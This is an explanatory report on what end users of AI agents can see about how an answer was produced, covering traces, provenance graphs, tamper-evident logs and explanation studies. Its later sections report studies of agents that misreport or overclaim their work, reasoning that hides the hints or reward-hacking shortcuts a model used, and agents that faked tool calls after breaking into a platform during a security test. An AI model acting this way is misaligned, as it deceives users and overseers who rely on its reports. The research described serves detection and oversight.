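# What end users of AI agents need to see about how an answer was produced

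## What happens between the question and the answer

An AI agent is a system that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a search engine, a web browser, files or program code, before it returns a result. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the request, picks a step, reads the output and picks the next step. The user sees the result and, depending on the product, some account of the steps. A disclosure is anything a product shows about how an answer was produced, such as a link to a source, a list of visited pages, a warning or a request for permission. The usual argument for disclosures is that people who can see how an agent worked can catch its mistakes. Researchers have only recently begun to study how often people do catch agents' mistakes.

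### One task, step by step

A parent plans to take two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old to the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year, and asks an agent how much annual passes would save over day tickets. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave this task to twelve employees of a large technology firm in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser and can write and run code. The example below uses the aquarium's prices from late 2026 and shows the most common way the participants' runs went wrong.

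The agent first writes a plan: find the price of a pass, find the day price for each member of the family, multiply by four, and subtract. Magentic-UI shows the plan and lets the user edit it before anything else happens. The plan is sound, and a parent who reads it will probably approve it.

Next the agent searches for the Seattle Aquarium's website and opens the *Membership* page, which lists six levels. The Family level costs $249 a year and covers up to two adults and six children, so the agent chooses it. It passes over the Dual level, which costs $149, covers two adults and lets them bring two guests at half price on every visit.

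Day tickets are harder to price. The Seattle Aquarium charges more on busy dates and up to 20% less to people who buy two weeks ahead. It also has a separate price for Washington State residents, which online buyers claim by ticking a box. The agent leaves the box unticked, so it treats the family as out-of-state visitors. The two-year-old gets in free. The five-year-old needs a youth ticket, which is for ages 4 to 12 according to the aquarium's *Plan Your Visit* page. The agent cannot find the price of that ticket, so it uses an estimate, as the agent did in six of the twelve completed runs that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed. It then adds up the total without stopping to ask the user.

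If *a* is the adult price, *y* the youth price and *P* the price of the pass, the saving is

4(2*a* + *y*) − *P*.

The ticket reseller JTR Holidays lists advance tickets at $46.77 for an adult and $35.07 for a youth. These prices are only an illustration, since the aquarium's own prices change from day to day. At these prices, a family pass saves $265.44. If the agent estimated the youth ticket at $25 instead, the saving would be $225.16, and the parent would see one line saying that a family pass would save about $225.

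That line is wrong by $40, because every dollar of error in the youth price changes the result by $4. The advice to buy the pass is still right, but the error would have reversed it if the question had been about two visits a year. In that case the listed prices favour the pass by about $8, while the estimated price makes it look about $12 too expensive. There is also a cheaper pass at the listed prices, since a Dual membership with the five-year-old as a half-price guest costs about $30 less over the year than the Family level. Seattle Aquarium's *Hours, Discounts, Groups* page lists $5 tickets and a $50 family membership for Washington residents who hold certain benefit cards, and those prices would shrink the saving to $10.

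The answer shows none of this. Ten of the twelve completed runs in the study ended with a wrong result, and the final line of a wrong run reads much like the final line of a correct one.

### Tool calls and traces

The agent made a tool call when it opened the membership page. A tool call is one use of an outside resource, including the inputs (here, the page's address) and the result returned (the page's text). In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) point out that some tools bring information in, as a weather service does, while others change something in the world, such as by saving a file or buying a ticket. The aquarium task needs only the first kind, so its mistakes cost the parent money only if the parent acts on them.

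The trace is the step-by-step account of the run that an interface shows the user. In Magentic-UI, it contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. Engineers use the word more broadly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes the traces of programming agents as tool calls with their inputs and results, mixed with the agent's commentary, and notes that most research uses them for debugging.

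Traces grow long quickly. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web-agent runs by hand and marked each step a person would need to check the answer. The average run had about 12 steps and visited about 5 pages, but only 3 of the steps, a quarter, held evidence. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches, and routine navigation such as loading a homepage or scrolling. The models in those runs were old by late 2026, and newer agents take on longer jobs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sampled 100 runs in which a more recent agent handled requests such as auditing someone's subscriptions in a simulated set of personal data. The median run had 20 tool calls and 53 recorded events. If the same share of events holds evidence as in the web runs, which nobody has shown, the user would have to pick out about 13 of the 53.

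### Who needs to know what

The parent is an end user, someone who relies on an agent's answer without having built the system, usually without technical training. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) reduce what such a person wants to know to three questions: why did I get this result, how did the agent arrive at it, and what does it mean for me? For the aquarium, the answer to the second question is long and mostly useless to the parent, but a short statement that the youth price is a guess would help.

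A developer, who builds or repairs the agent, has nearly the opposite need. The developer needs to know why the youth price did not turn up. Perhaps the ticket calendar failed to load, or the agent never clicked on a date. The developer can tell only by looking at the failed steps, which a parent would gladly skip.

Raza and colleagues put developers and operators in one class, but the organisation that deploys an agent often did not build it and has questions of its own. An employer or a hospital wants to know who may use the agent, which data it can reach and, if someone complains, what it did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* help page describes controls that let the administrators of a company account decide who can run tasks, with separate settings for browser use and network access. Controlling access does not guarantee that administrators can see what the agent did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT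 agent* page, which covers an earlier product that has since been withdrawn, describes compliance logs that contained the conversations but not the agent's individual actions.

Recipients get an agent's work from someone else and did not run the agent themselves. If the parent forwards the $225 figure to a grandparent who has offered to pay, the grandparent is a recipient. So is a patient whose doctor used an agent to draft a letter, or an applicant whose file an agent summarised. Recipients usually have no trace to open and may not know that an agent was involved.

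### What a person can do with a disclosure

If the parent learns that the youth price is an estimate, accepting the answer anyway may be sensible, since the pass is much cheaper for four visits. The parent can also correct the agent by supplying the price or the family's home state, or look up the price on the aquarium's calendar. The parent can stop the run only while it is in progress, so a disclosure that arrives with the final answer comes too late for that. Contesting a result, which means asking whoever is responsible to reconsider it, matters most to recipients, because they cannot correct or stop a run they never saw.

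How useful a disclosure is therefore depends partly on when it is made. Bansal and colleagues say that before the run, an agent should convey what it can do and what it is about to do; during the run, what it is doing; and afterwards, whether it reached the goal. Side effects, such as a changed file or a sent message, need reporting both during and after the run. The parent can answer a question about residency in one word at the planning stage, but if the issue is only found in the trace afterwards, the calculation has to be done again.

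### Judging oversight by what people accept and reject

Companies can easily ask users whether they trust an agent, like it, or feel sure of its answers, but users can give high scores on any of these and still oversee the agent poorly. One participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent had strayed from the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

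The better measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. It requires two numbers, the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they reject, called the detection rate. A single score for correct decisions hides the difference between these two numbers, as the example of three imaginary users shows.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions in 100, agent right 90 times | Correct decisions in 100, agent right 60 times |
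|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90 | 60 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 10 | 40 |
| Checks with some care | 90% | 70% | 88 | 82 |

With an agent that is right nine times in ten, the person who never checks outscores the one who catches most of the errors. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the checker accepts, and *d* the detection rate. Checking gives more correct decisions than blanket acceptance only if

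(1 − *p*)*d* > *p*(1 − *a*),

that is, if the errors caught outnumber the good answers thrown away. When *p* and *a* are both 0.9, the detection rate has to exceed 90%. When *p* is 0.6, anything above 15% will do. So the better agents get, the less a plain accuracy score reveals about the person overseeing them.

Checking a good agent can still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Rejecting a right answer may waste ten minutes on looking things up, whereas accepting a wrong one may mean losing the price of a non-refundable pass. If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times the harm of rejecting a right one, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by *k*. The careful user in the table then does better than the person who accepts everything once *k* passes about 1.3, even with the agent that is right 90 times in 100.

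Scoring right and wrong answers separately also changes how experimental results are interpreted. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve new participants a redesigned trace and an ordinary one, with half of the answers right and half wrong. Participants made slightly more correct decisions with the redesigned trace, 77% against 73%. The reported averages imply that they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with either design, and that the whole gain came from accepting all 24 right answers with the redesigned trace, up from 22 with the ordinary one. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the redesigned trace, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but measuring confidence alone would have made the redesign look successful.

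Any such measure still requires someone to decide what counts as wrong. One participant asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, got five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". Experimenters mostly avoid this judgment by choosing questions with one correct answer. Outside the laboratory, an answer can be accurate for most people but unsuited to the person who asked, such as a price for out-of-state visitors given to a family from Tacoma, and accepting it is still overreliance.

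### What products show in late 2026

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, runs on the company's paid plans and can use a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user follows progress in the conversation and can leave while the agent continues. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and the user can take over the browser. The instructions end by advising users to check the result and its sources before relying on it, but they do not mention a list of the assumptions the agent made. For the desktop app, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page.

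Products made for research show users more of the process than an ordinary search does. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a plan that the user can edit before the work starts, and a finished report with citations, a list of the sources used, and an activity history. For an ordinary ChatGPT search, OpenAI's *Search and deep research* describes a small globe icon, which indicates that the model searched the web, and citation links that users can click. Zhang and colleagues note that Google's Gemini also provides source links, either in the text or in a side panel.

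The activity history can record the kind of choice that the aquarium answer left out. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a reviewer's request for data on people aged 35 to 50. The activity history noted that sources divided ages differently and that the agent would use the nearest bands, such as 35 to 54 for figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. A reader had to open the history to see that note.

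The text that the model generates while working towards an answer, often called its reasoning, lies behind the activity history. Companies usually keep this text from users, according to *What is reasoning*, a developer's blog post of August 2026. Models with openly published weights are the exception. Their reasoning can be long and confusing, and the post gives this as a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see.

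## How a run is recorded, and whether the account shown matches it

Nobody can trace the $225 in the aquarium answer back to its sources unless the system stored the steps behind it. A provenance record stores which sources, tools and steps an output came from and how they depend on one another. An interface may draw on such a record, on text the agent wrote about its own work, or on both, and the two can look much alike on the screen.

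### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan separated why-provenance from where-provenance in 2001, and Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen added how-provenance in 2007.

Suppose a database has a table of people who need tickets, with rows *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the adults and *f*₃ for the five-year-old. A second table lists prices, with row *p*₁ for adults and *p*₂ for youths. A query matches people to prices, and one of the rows it returns contains the five-year-old and $35.07. The why-provenance of that row is the set of input rows that together justify it, here *f*₃ and *p*₂. Without either of them, the query would not return that row. The where-provenance of the $35.07 is the cell it came from, the price field of *p*₂.

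How-provenance describes the way the input rows combined. If the query asks only which kinds of ticket the family needs, the result "adult" has the how-provenance

*f*₁·*p*₁ + *f*₂·*p*₁.

Multiplication means the query used the rows together, and addition means either combination is enough. If one parent stays home, *f*₁ drops out and *f*₂·*p*₁ remains, so the family still needs an adult ticket. Replacing every letter with 1 gives 2, the number of adult tickets.

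A database can work out exactly which inputs produced a result because a query is a fixed rule, but no comparable rule describes how a language model gets from its input to its output. When the model writes a number, anything in the text it was given may have affected that number, including pages unrelated to the question. Records of agent runs therefore use coarser relations between inputs and outputs.

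### The aquarium run as a PROV graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, published PROV, a general model of provenance. PROV has three main elements: entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a file or a price. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A PROV agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so the parent and the AI system are both agents in this sense.

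Most of the information is in the relations. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. These relations describe the aquarium run, with the estimated youth price and the reseller's adult price, as follows.

| Entity | Was generated by | The activity used | Was derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass price, $249 | Reading the *Membership* page | *Membership* page | *Membership* page |
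| Adult price, $46.77 | Reading the ticket page | Ticket page | Ticket page |
| Youth price, $25 | Estimating | Request, ticket page | No source |
| Saving, $225.16 | Calculating | Request, all three prices | Request, all three prices |

The AI agent carried out all four activities on behalf of the parent, and PROV has relations for that too.

The estimating step used the ticket page in the sense that the model had its text. But the page gave no youth price, so no *was derived from* link runs from the $25 to the page. PROV allows this because an activity can use one thing and generate another that isn't derived from it. A program could start at the saving, follow the derivation links backwards, and flag every number that leads to neither a page nor the parent's request, which here would be only the $25.

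Such a flag is only as reliable as the recording. A missing link may mean that a number has no source, or that its source wasn't recorded. If the software lets the model fill in the links, the model can falsely link the $25 to the ticket page.

An answer can correctly link its adult price to the aquarium's ticket page and still be wrong, because that price might be the one for out-of-state visitors. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the provenance of agent runs, extends PROV partly for this reason. Two of its nine relations, *support* and *contradict*, have no counterpart in PROV because they compare the content of two items rather than record how either came about. Another, *depend on*, holds only if a step would have gone differently without the earlier item. The log alone can't establish this, so someone has to rerun the task without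 the item or do something equivalent.

### What a tool-call record has to hold

All of these links depend on the records of individual tool calls. A usable record must include at least the tool, the arguments the agent gave it, the result, and the later steps that used the result.

The call that opened the ticket page shows why each is needed. The tool was a browser and the arguments included the page's address, but the price also depends on the date selected and on whether the box for Washington residents is checked. The record has to include the state of the whole form, because a log of clicks has no entry for a box the agent never touched and so would not show the mistaken assumption about where the family lives.

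The recorded result has to be the text or image that came back rather than a link, because the parent who follows the link next week may see a different price. In this run, the result also shows that no youth price appeared.

When an agent makes a call, the recorder cannot yet identify which later steps will use the result. It can give each result an identifier for later steps to refer to, or someone can work out the connections afterwards. Ordinary logs often put a call, its arguments and its result in one entry. Wang and colleagues separate the call, which is an event, from the output, whose content can support a later claim.

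Raza and colleagues propose the Minimal Explanation Packet, a standard bundle for auditors. It would contain a summary of the plan, the tools' inputs and outputs, and fingerprints that would reveal later changes to the evidence. They have not tested it on a deployed system or with users.

### From a log to a graph

Most logs list events in the order they happened, which is easy to record but shows little about which step depended on which. In the aquarium run, the agent reads the pass price near the beginning but uses it only in the final subtraction, after the trouble over day tickets. Two neighbouring entries, such as the *Membership* page and the ticket page, may be unrelated. Wang and colleagues keep the times as labels on the events and leave "came after" out of their list of relations.

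*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that recovers the missing links from existing logs. The prototype turns each tool call into an activity and each input, output or file into an entity. The log pairs each call with its own output, so that link is certain, but it is hard to find out which later calls used the output.

AgentTrails starts with exact matches. For each output *e* of call *j*, it collects a set of identifying strings *K*(*e*), such as a file name, a web address or a storage number. For each call *i*, it collects the set *R*ᵢ of strings that the arguments refer to. It draws a link from *e* to call *i* if

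*K*(*e*) ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*,

that is, if the later call names something that the earlier call produced. Because links only run forwards in time, the graph can contain no circles. If an agent repeats a step, the graph shows several separate activities.

AgentTrails then looks for weaker signs of a link, such as a value, search term or column name that appears in an earlier result and again in a later argument. It stores these as candidate links. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. AgentTrails accepts a change only if it refers to items that exist, is consistent with the order of events, and fits the format. The exact links, the candidate links and the model's edits remain distinguishable in the finished graph.

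The aquarium's numbers would all fall into the weaker class. The 249 in the calculation is linked to the 249 on the *Membership* page only because the values are equal, and that match happens to be right. The 25 was a guess and should match nothing, but if the agent opened a page that mentions a $25 parking fee, the same method could propose that page as the source of the youth price. An interface built on such a graph would need to show users which links are exact.

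Wu and colleagues demonstrate the graphs on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph shows several separately computed quantities feeding into one constant, which then feeds two further calculations. This structure is hard to see in the log. They have also marked all 234 true links in ten traces by hand, and they call the first results promising, but they have not finished the evaluation. They built the prototype for developers and analysts, so it provides no evidence about how the parent would interpret such a graph.

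### What drops out of the record

A graph that runs backwards from the answer leaves out whatever did not feed into the answer. If the agent searched for the youth price and found nothing, the raw log records the search, but the graph omits it because no number derives from it. The graph also omits any page the agent read but did not use, such as one listing the Dual membership. The parent would need these entries to learn that the $25 is a guess made after a failed search, or that a cheaper pass exists. A designer who trims the trace to the evidence behind the answer will remove them unless the design makes an exception.

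Authorisation is missing for a different reason. The graphs in AgentTrails consist of tool calls and data, with no way to represent a person. Wang and colleagues include permissions in what a log of tool use should contain, but none of their nine relations connects an action with whoever approved it. PROV can express that someone acted on another's behalf, so the gap comes from how records are made in practice. It hardly matters for the aquarium question, but if the agent had bought the pass, the parent might want to show that nobody had agreed to the purchase.

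### Hash-chained logs

A complete record is of little use in a dispute if its owner can quietly change it. A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some content, and any change to the content gives a different fingerprint. In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *r*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* is the hash function. Someone who changes the youth price in entry 12 from $25 to $35.07 changes *h*₁₂, which no longer fits *h*₁₃, and so on to the end.

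*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that keeps such a log inside an agent. The log covers tool calls, model calls, data access, and approvals, and anyone can check the chain without the vendor's permission. The package stores a hash of each value and a redacted summary instead of the raw arguments, which protects privacy but may leave out detail a user needs.

The chain offers weak protection against the person who holds it. A vendor can delete an embarrassing day or edit an entry, then recompute the fingerprints so that the whole log is consistent. As Zorz explains, the remedy is an outside witness who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The vendor can still rewrite entries added since the witness last did this, and a witness can't help with events that the software never logged.

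A chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent writes "checked the youth price" in the log without having checked, the chain preserves that false entry like any other.

The package is new, and its developer, Brian Kuan, told Zorz that most adopters were still trying it out. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of recording systems and found none that mentioned tamper-evidence or signing. For now, a user who is shown an agent's log generally has to trust the company that kept it.

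### Three kinds of account

Wang and colleagues classify the links in a provenance record by how they were created, and the same classification works for what users see. The most dependable entries are events logged by the software that runs the agent, such as the browser opening a page. This log can be incomplete, but it doesn't depend on what the model later writes about the run.

A person or a model can also derive an account from the log afterwards, such as a summary of grouped actions in a trace. The summary can misread or skip an entry, but anyone with access to the log can check the summary against it.

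The agent's own account of what it did and why is the weakest kind of record. Wang and colleagues call such statements *declared*. Citations that the agent attaches to its sentences are declared, since the cited page may not support the sentence. The model's written reasoning is also declared, because it is more generated text and not a recording of the computation behind the answer.

Companies can mix these kinds in a product without telling users. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared companies' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave callers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's default varied by model, and some models left the reasoning out altogether. A summary of reasoning may look like the second kind of account because it is derived from another text, but that text is the third kind. Even an accurate summary will therefore lack anything the reasoning omitted.

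### How often written reasoning leaves out the cause

An account is faithful if it matches what the system did. To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key, and pick out the runs in which the model follows the hint. If the reasoning in those runs never mentions the hint, it has left out a cause of the answer.

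In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. On average, the models' reasoning acknowledged a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases and a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer in 35.5%.

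Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) studied 10,506 cases in which a model's answer followed a hint, searching the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most forthcoming model in the other study, left the hint out of its visible answer in at least 92.5% of cases. A model can therefore write fairly open reasoning and still give the user an answer that leaves out what it relied on.

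The word search misses paraphrases, and a word such as "source" or "pattern" is more likely to appear by chance in the reasoning than in the answer, because the reasoning is far longer. In other work, Young found that changing only the scoring method could move a measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. The models were also much weaker than the best of late 2026, and exam questions with planted hints differ from an agent's normal work. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the large differences between models suggest that a designer cannot assume a model's reasoning is complete without testing that model.

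Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Google analysed how often the model mentioned its shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without properly doing the task.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from the report. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related wording in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures all count the same shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a similar run that kept the reasoning out of view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the direct pressure on the reasoning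 is the likely cause.

Anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. A company that showed customers its models' reasoning and then trained the models to write reasoning that customers liked would run a similar risk.

The reasoning text is still useful. At the start of Google's run, it mentioned almost nine in ten shortcuts, and a reader could have caught those. If the reasoning contains an admission, such as "I could not find the youth price, so I will assume $25", the user should usually take it seriously. The lack of an admission is much weaker evidence that the model didn't guess, because it may have guessed without writing that down.

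### How often agents misreport their work

An agent's closing report is easier to check than its reasoning because it mostly describes actions, which can be compared with a log, rather than their causes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. A claim counted as unsupported only if the missing evidence concerned something specific, so leaving a program untested was not enough by itself.

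Many false claims accompanied real work. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Another pushed a correction to a website and reported the live version as "deployed and healthy", but its health check had examined the previous version. To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded running time.

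Those users could mostly test the software themselves. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied work that is harder to check from the result. They asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payment service, and to report how they had done it. A program compared the log with the files and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that occurred nowhere else.

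By this generous standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the report described the review as complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. This means 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Among incomplete runs, the share with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models from the same company were no more honest about the gaps.

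The false claims hid faults that the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew to look further.

These rates may not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and newer models have come out since. Yang and colleagues' sample is closer to everyday use, but it covers only programming. How often agents misreport other everyday tasks, such as a search for aquarium tickets, is unknown.

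Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the misleading reports. If graders cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of finished work, training rewards a model for claiming completion and may penalize it for admitting a gap. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI had already tried rewarding honest admissions of failure in an earlier model, and that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

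### Having a model check the report

If the log is available, software can check the report against it before the user sees either. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model. The checker splits a report into claims, finds the relevant log entries, and gives a verdict on each claim with supporting evidence. In a test on 2,356 claims that people had already judged, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its flags were correct.

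The same model did much worse when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report: it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The better result came from telling the model which kinds of error to look for and having it check the claims one by one.

FaithDetector caught one mistake that a busy reader would miss. An agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code contained a "Load more" button instead. The simpler check missed this. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. It flagged a claim that a standard installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. Users would learn to ignore the checker if it raised too many alarms like this.

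FaithDetector still missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, and it depends on the log containing the relevant events. It could use the log to establish that the agent never found a youth price, but not to determine whether $25 was a good guess.

### What an interface should rest on

An interface should base its statements about what happened on the logged events, not on the agent's description. It can generate statements such as "opened 31 of 40 files" or "no page returned a youth price" by counting, as Smyth and colleagues did. A summary written by a model is easier to read than a list of events, and users can still check it if each sentence links to the log entries that support it. The interface should leave out any sentence without a supporting entry or mark it as unsupported.

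The agent must not have access to the software that writes the log, because a log the agent can write to is just another version of its own account. Smyth and colleagues report that after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

The agent's own explanation is still useful because some assumptions produce no event to record. A log of clicks cannot show that the agent assumed the family were out-of-state visitors, but the agent may mention this in its reasoning. An interface can show such a statement, labeled as the agent's explanation and visibly separate from what the software recorded. It should never imply that the agent made no assumptions just because it mentioned none.

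## Explanations and visible reasoning

An accurate account of how an agent worked may not help anyone judge the answer. Researchers have studied this mostly with AI systems that give a single piece of advice, such as a diagnosis or the solution to an exam question, rather than with agents. In these experiments, an explanation is any text or picture that gives reasons for the advice. A language model's written reasoning is often used as an explanation, even though it may leave out what caused the answer.

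### Experiments before reasoning models

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for a system's output, expected explanations to reduce overreliance because people who saw a bad reason would reject the advice that came with it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested this on beer and book reviews, which participants judged as positive or negative, and on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so copying its answers would not raise their scores. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

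In the same year, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried making people think before they saw the AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose ingredients to swap for ones with fewer carbohydrates. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions.

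In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. On average, people and AI together beat people alone but did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no reliable difference. All of these experiments came out before companies released models that write long reasoning before they answer.

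### When checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations so often failed in earlier experiments because they saved people no work. Reading an explanation of a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage, and adding up calories ingredient by ingredient was about as hard as guessing them for the whole plate. Accepting the AI's answer took no effort. On this account, people choose whether to overrely on AI by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, and they should overrely less when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

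They set out the account in words, but a simple formula captures the main part of it. A user gains by checking an answer when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of checking, including the user's time.

Suppose a parent is about to spend $60 on a non-refundable booking that an agent recommended. The agent is wrong 5% of the time, a check would find 40% of its errors, and the parent values the time the check takes at $2. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.4 × $60 = $1.20, so the parent does better by not checking. Now suppose a new display puts the relevant evidence next to the answer, so that a check finds 65% of errors and takes half the time, which the parent values at $1. The expected gain rises to $1.95, so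 the parent does better by checking.

A check is worthwhile only when the agent's error rate *p* exceeds *c*/(*dL*), which is 8.3% with the old display and 2.6% with the new one. If the agent improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, skipping the check is reasonable even with the new display.

However, the parent doesn't know the true *p* and has to guess. If a well-written explanation lowers that guess from 5% to 2%, checking appears to be worth only $0.78, and the parent skips a worthwhile check. An explanation can therefore make checking seem less worthwhile even as it makes errors easier to find.

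The formula also leaves out false alarms. If checking leads the parent to reject 5% of right answers, and each such mistake costs $10, false alarms cost about 48 cents per check on average. The new display is useful enough to outweigh that cost, but a display that made people doubt everything would not be.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation, as in the earlier research. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, especially when they were easier to follow. People also accepted less wrong advice when a right answer earned them more money. Mazes are a favourable test for explanations, though, because anyone can see whether a proposed route runs through a wall.

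### Five displays of the same answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied an unfavourable case, in which people had almost no way to check the answers. High-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

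There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning, and the third saw a short summary of that reasoning by a different model. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation from a model told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that people accepted (*r*) and the share of all judgments that were correct (*A*). These two numbers are enough to work out the share of wrong answers that people accepted (*w*). Because half of the answers were right, *A* is the average of *r* and 1 − *w*, which gives

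*w* = 1 + *r* − 2*A*.

For the group that saw only the answer, *r* was 0.609 and *A* was 0.538, so *w* was about 0.53. A separate table in the paper reports *w* directly, with slightly different values.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, derived | Wrong answers accepted, as reported | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
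| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

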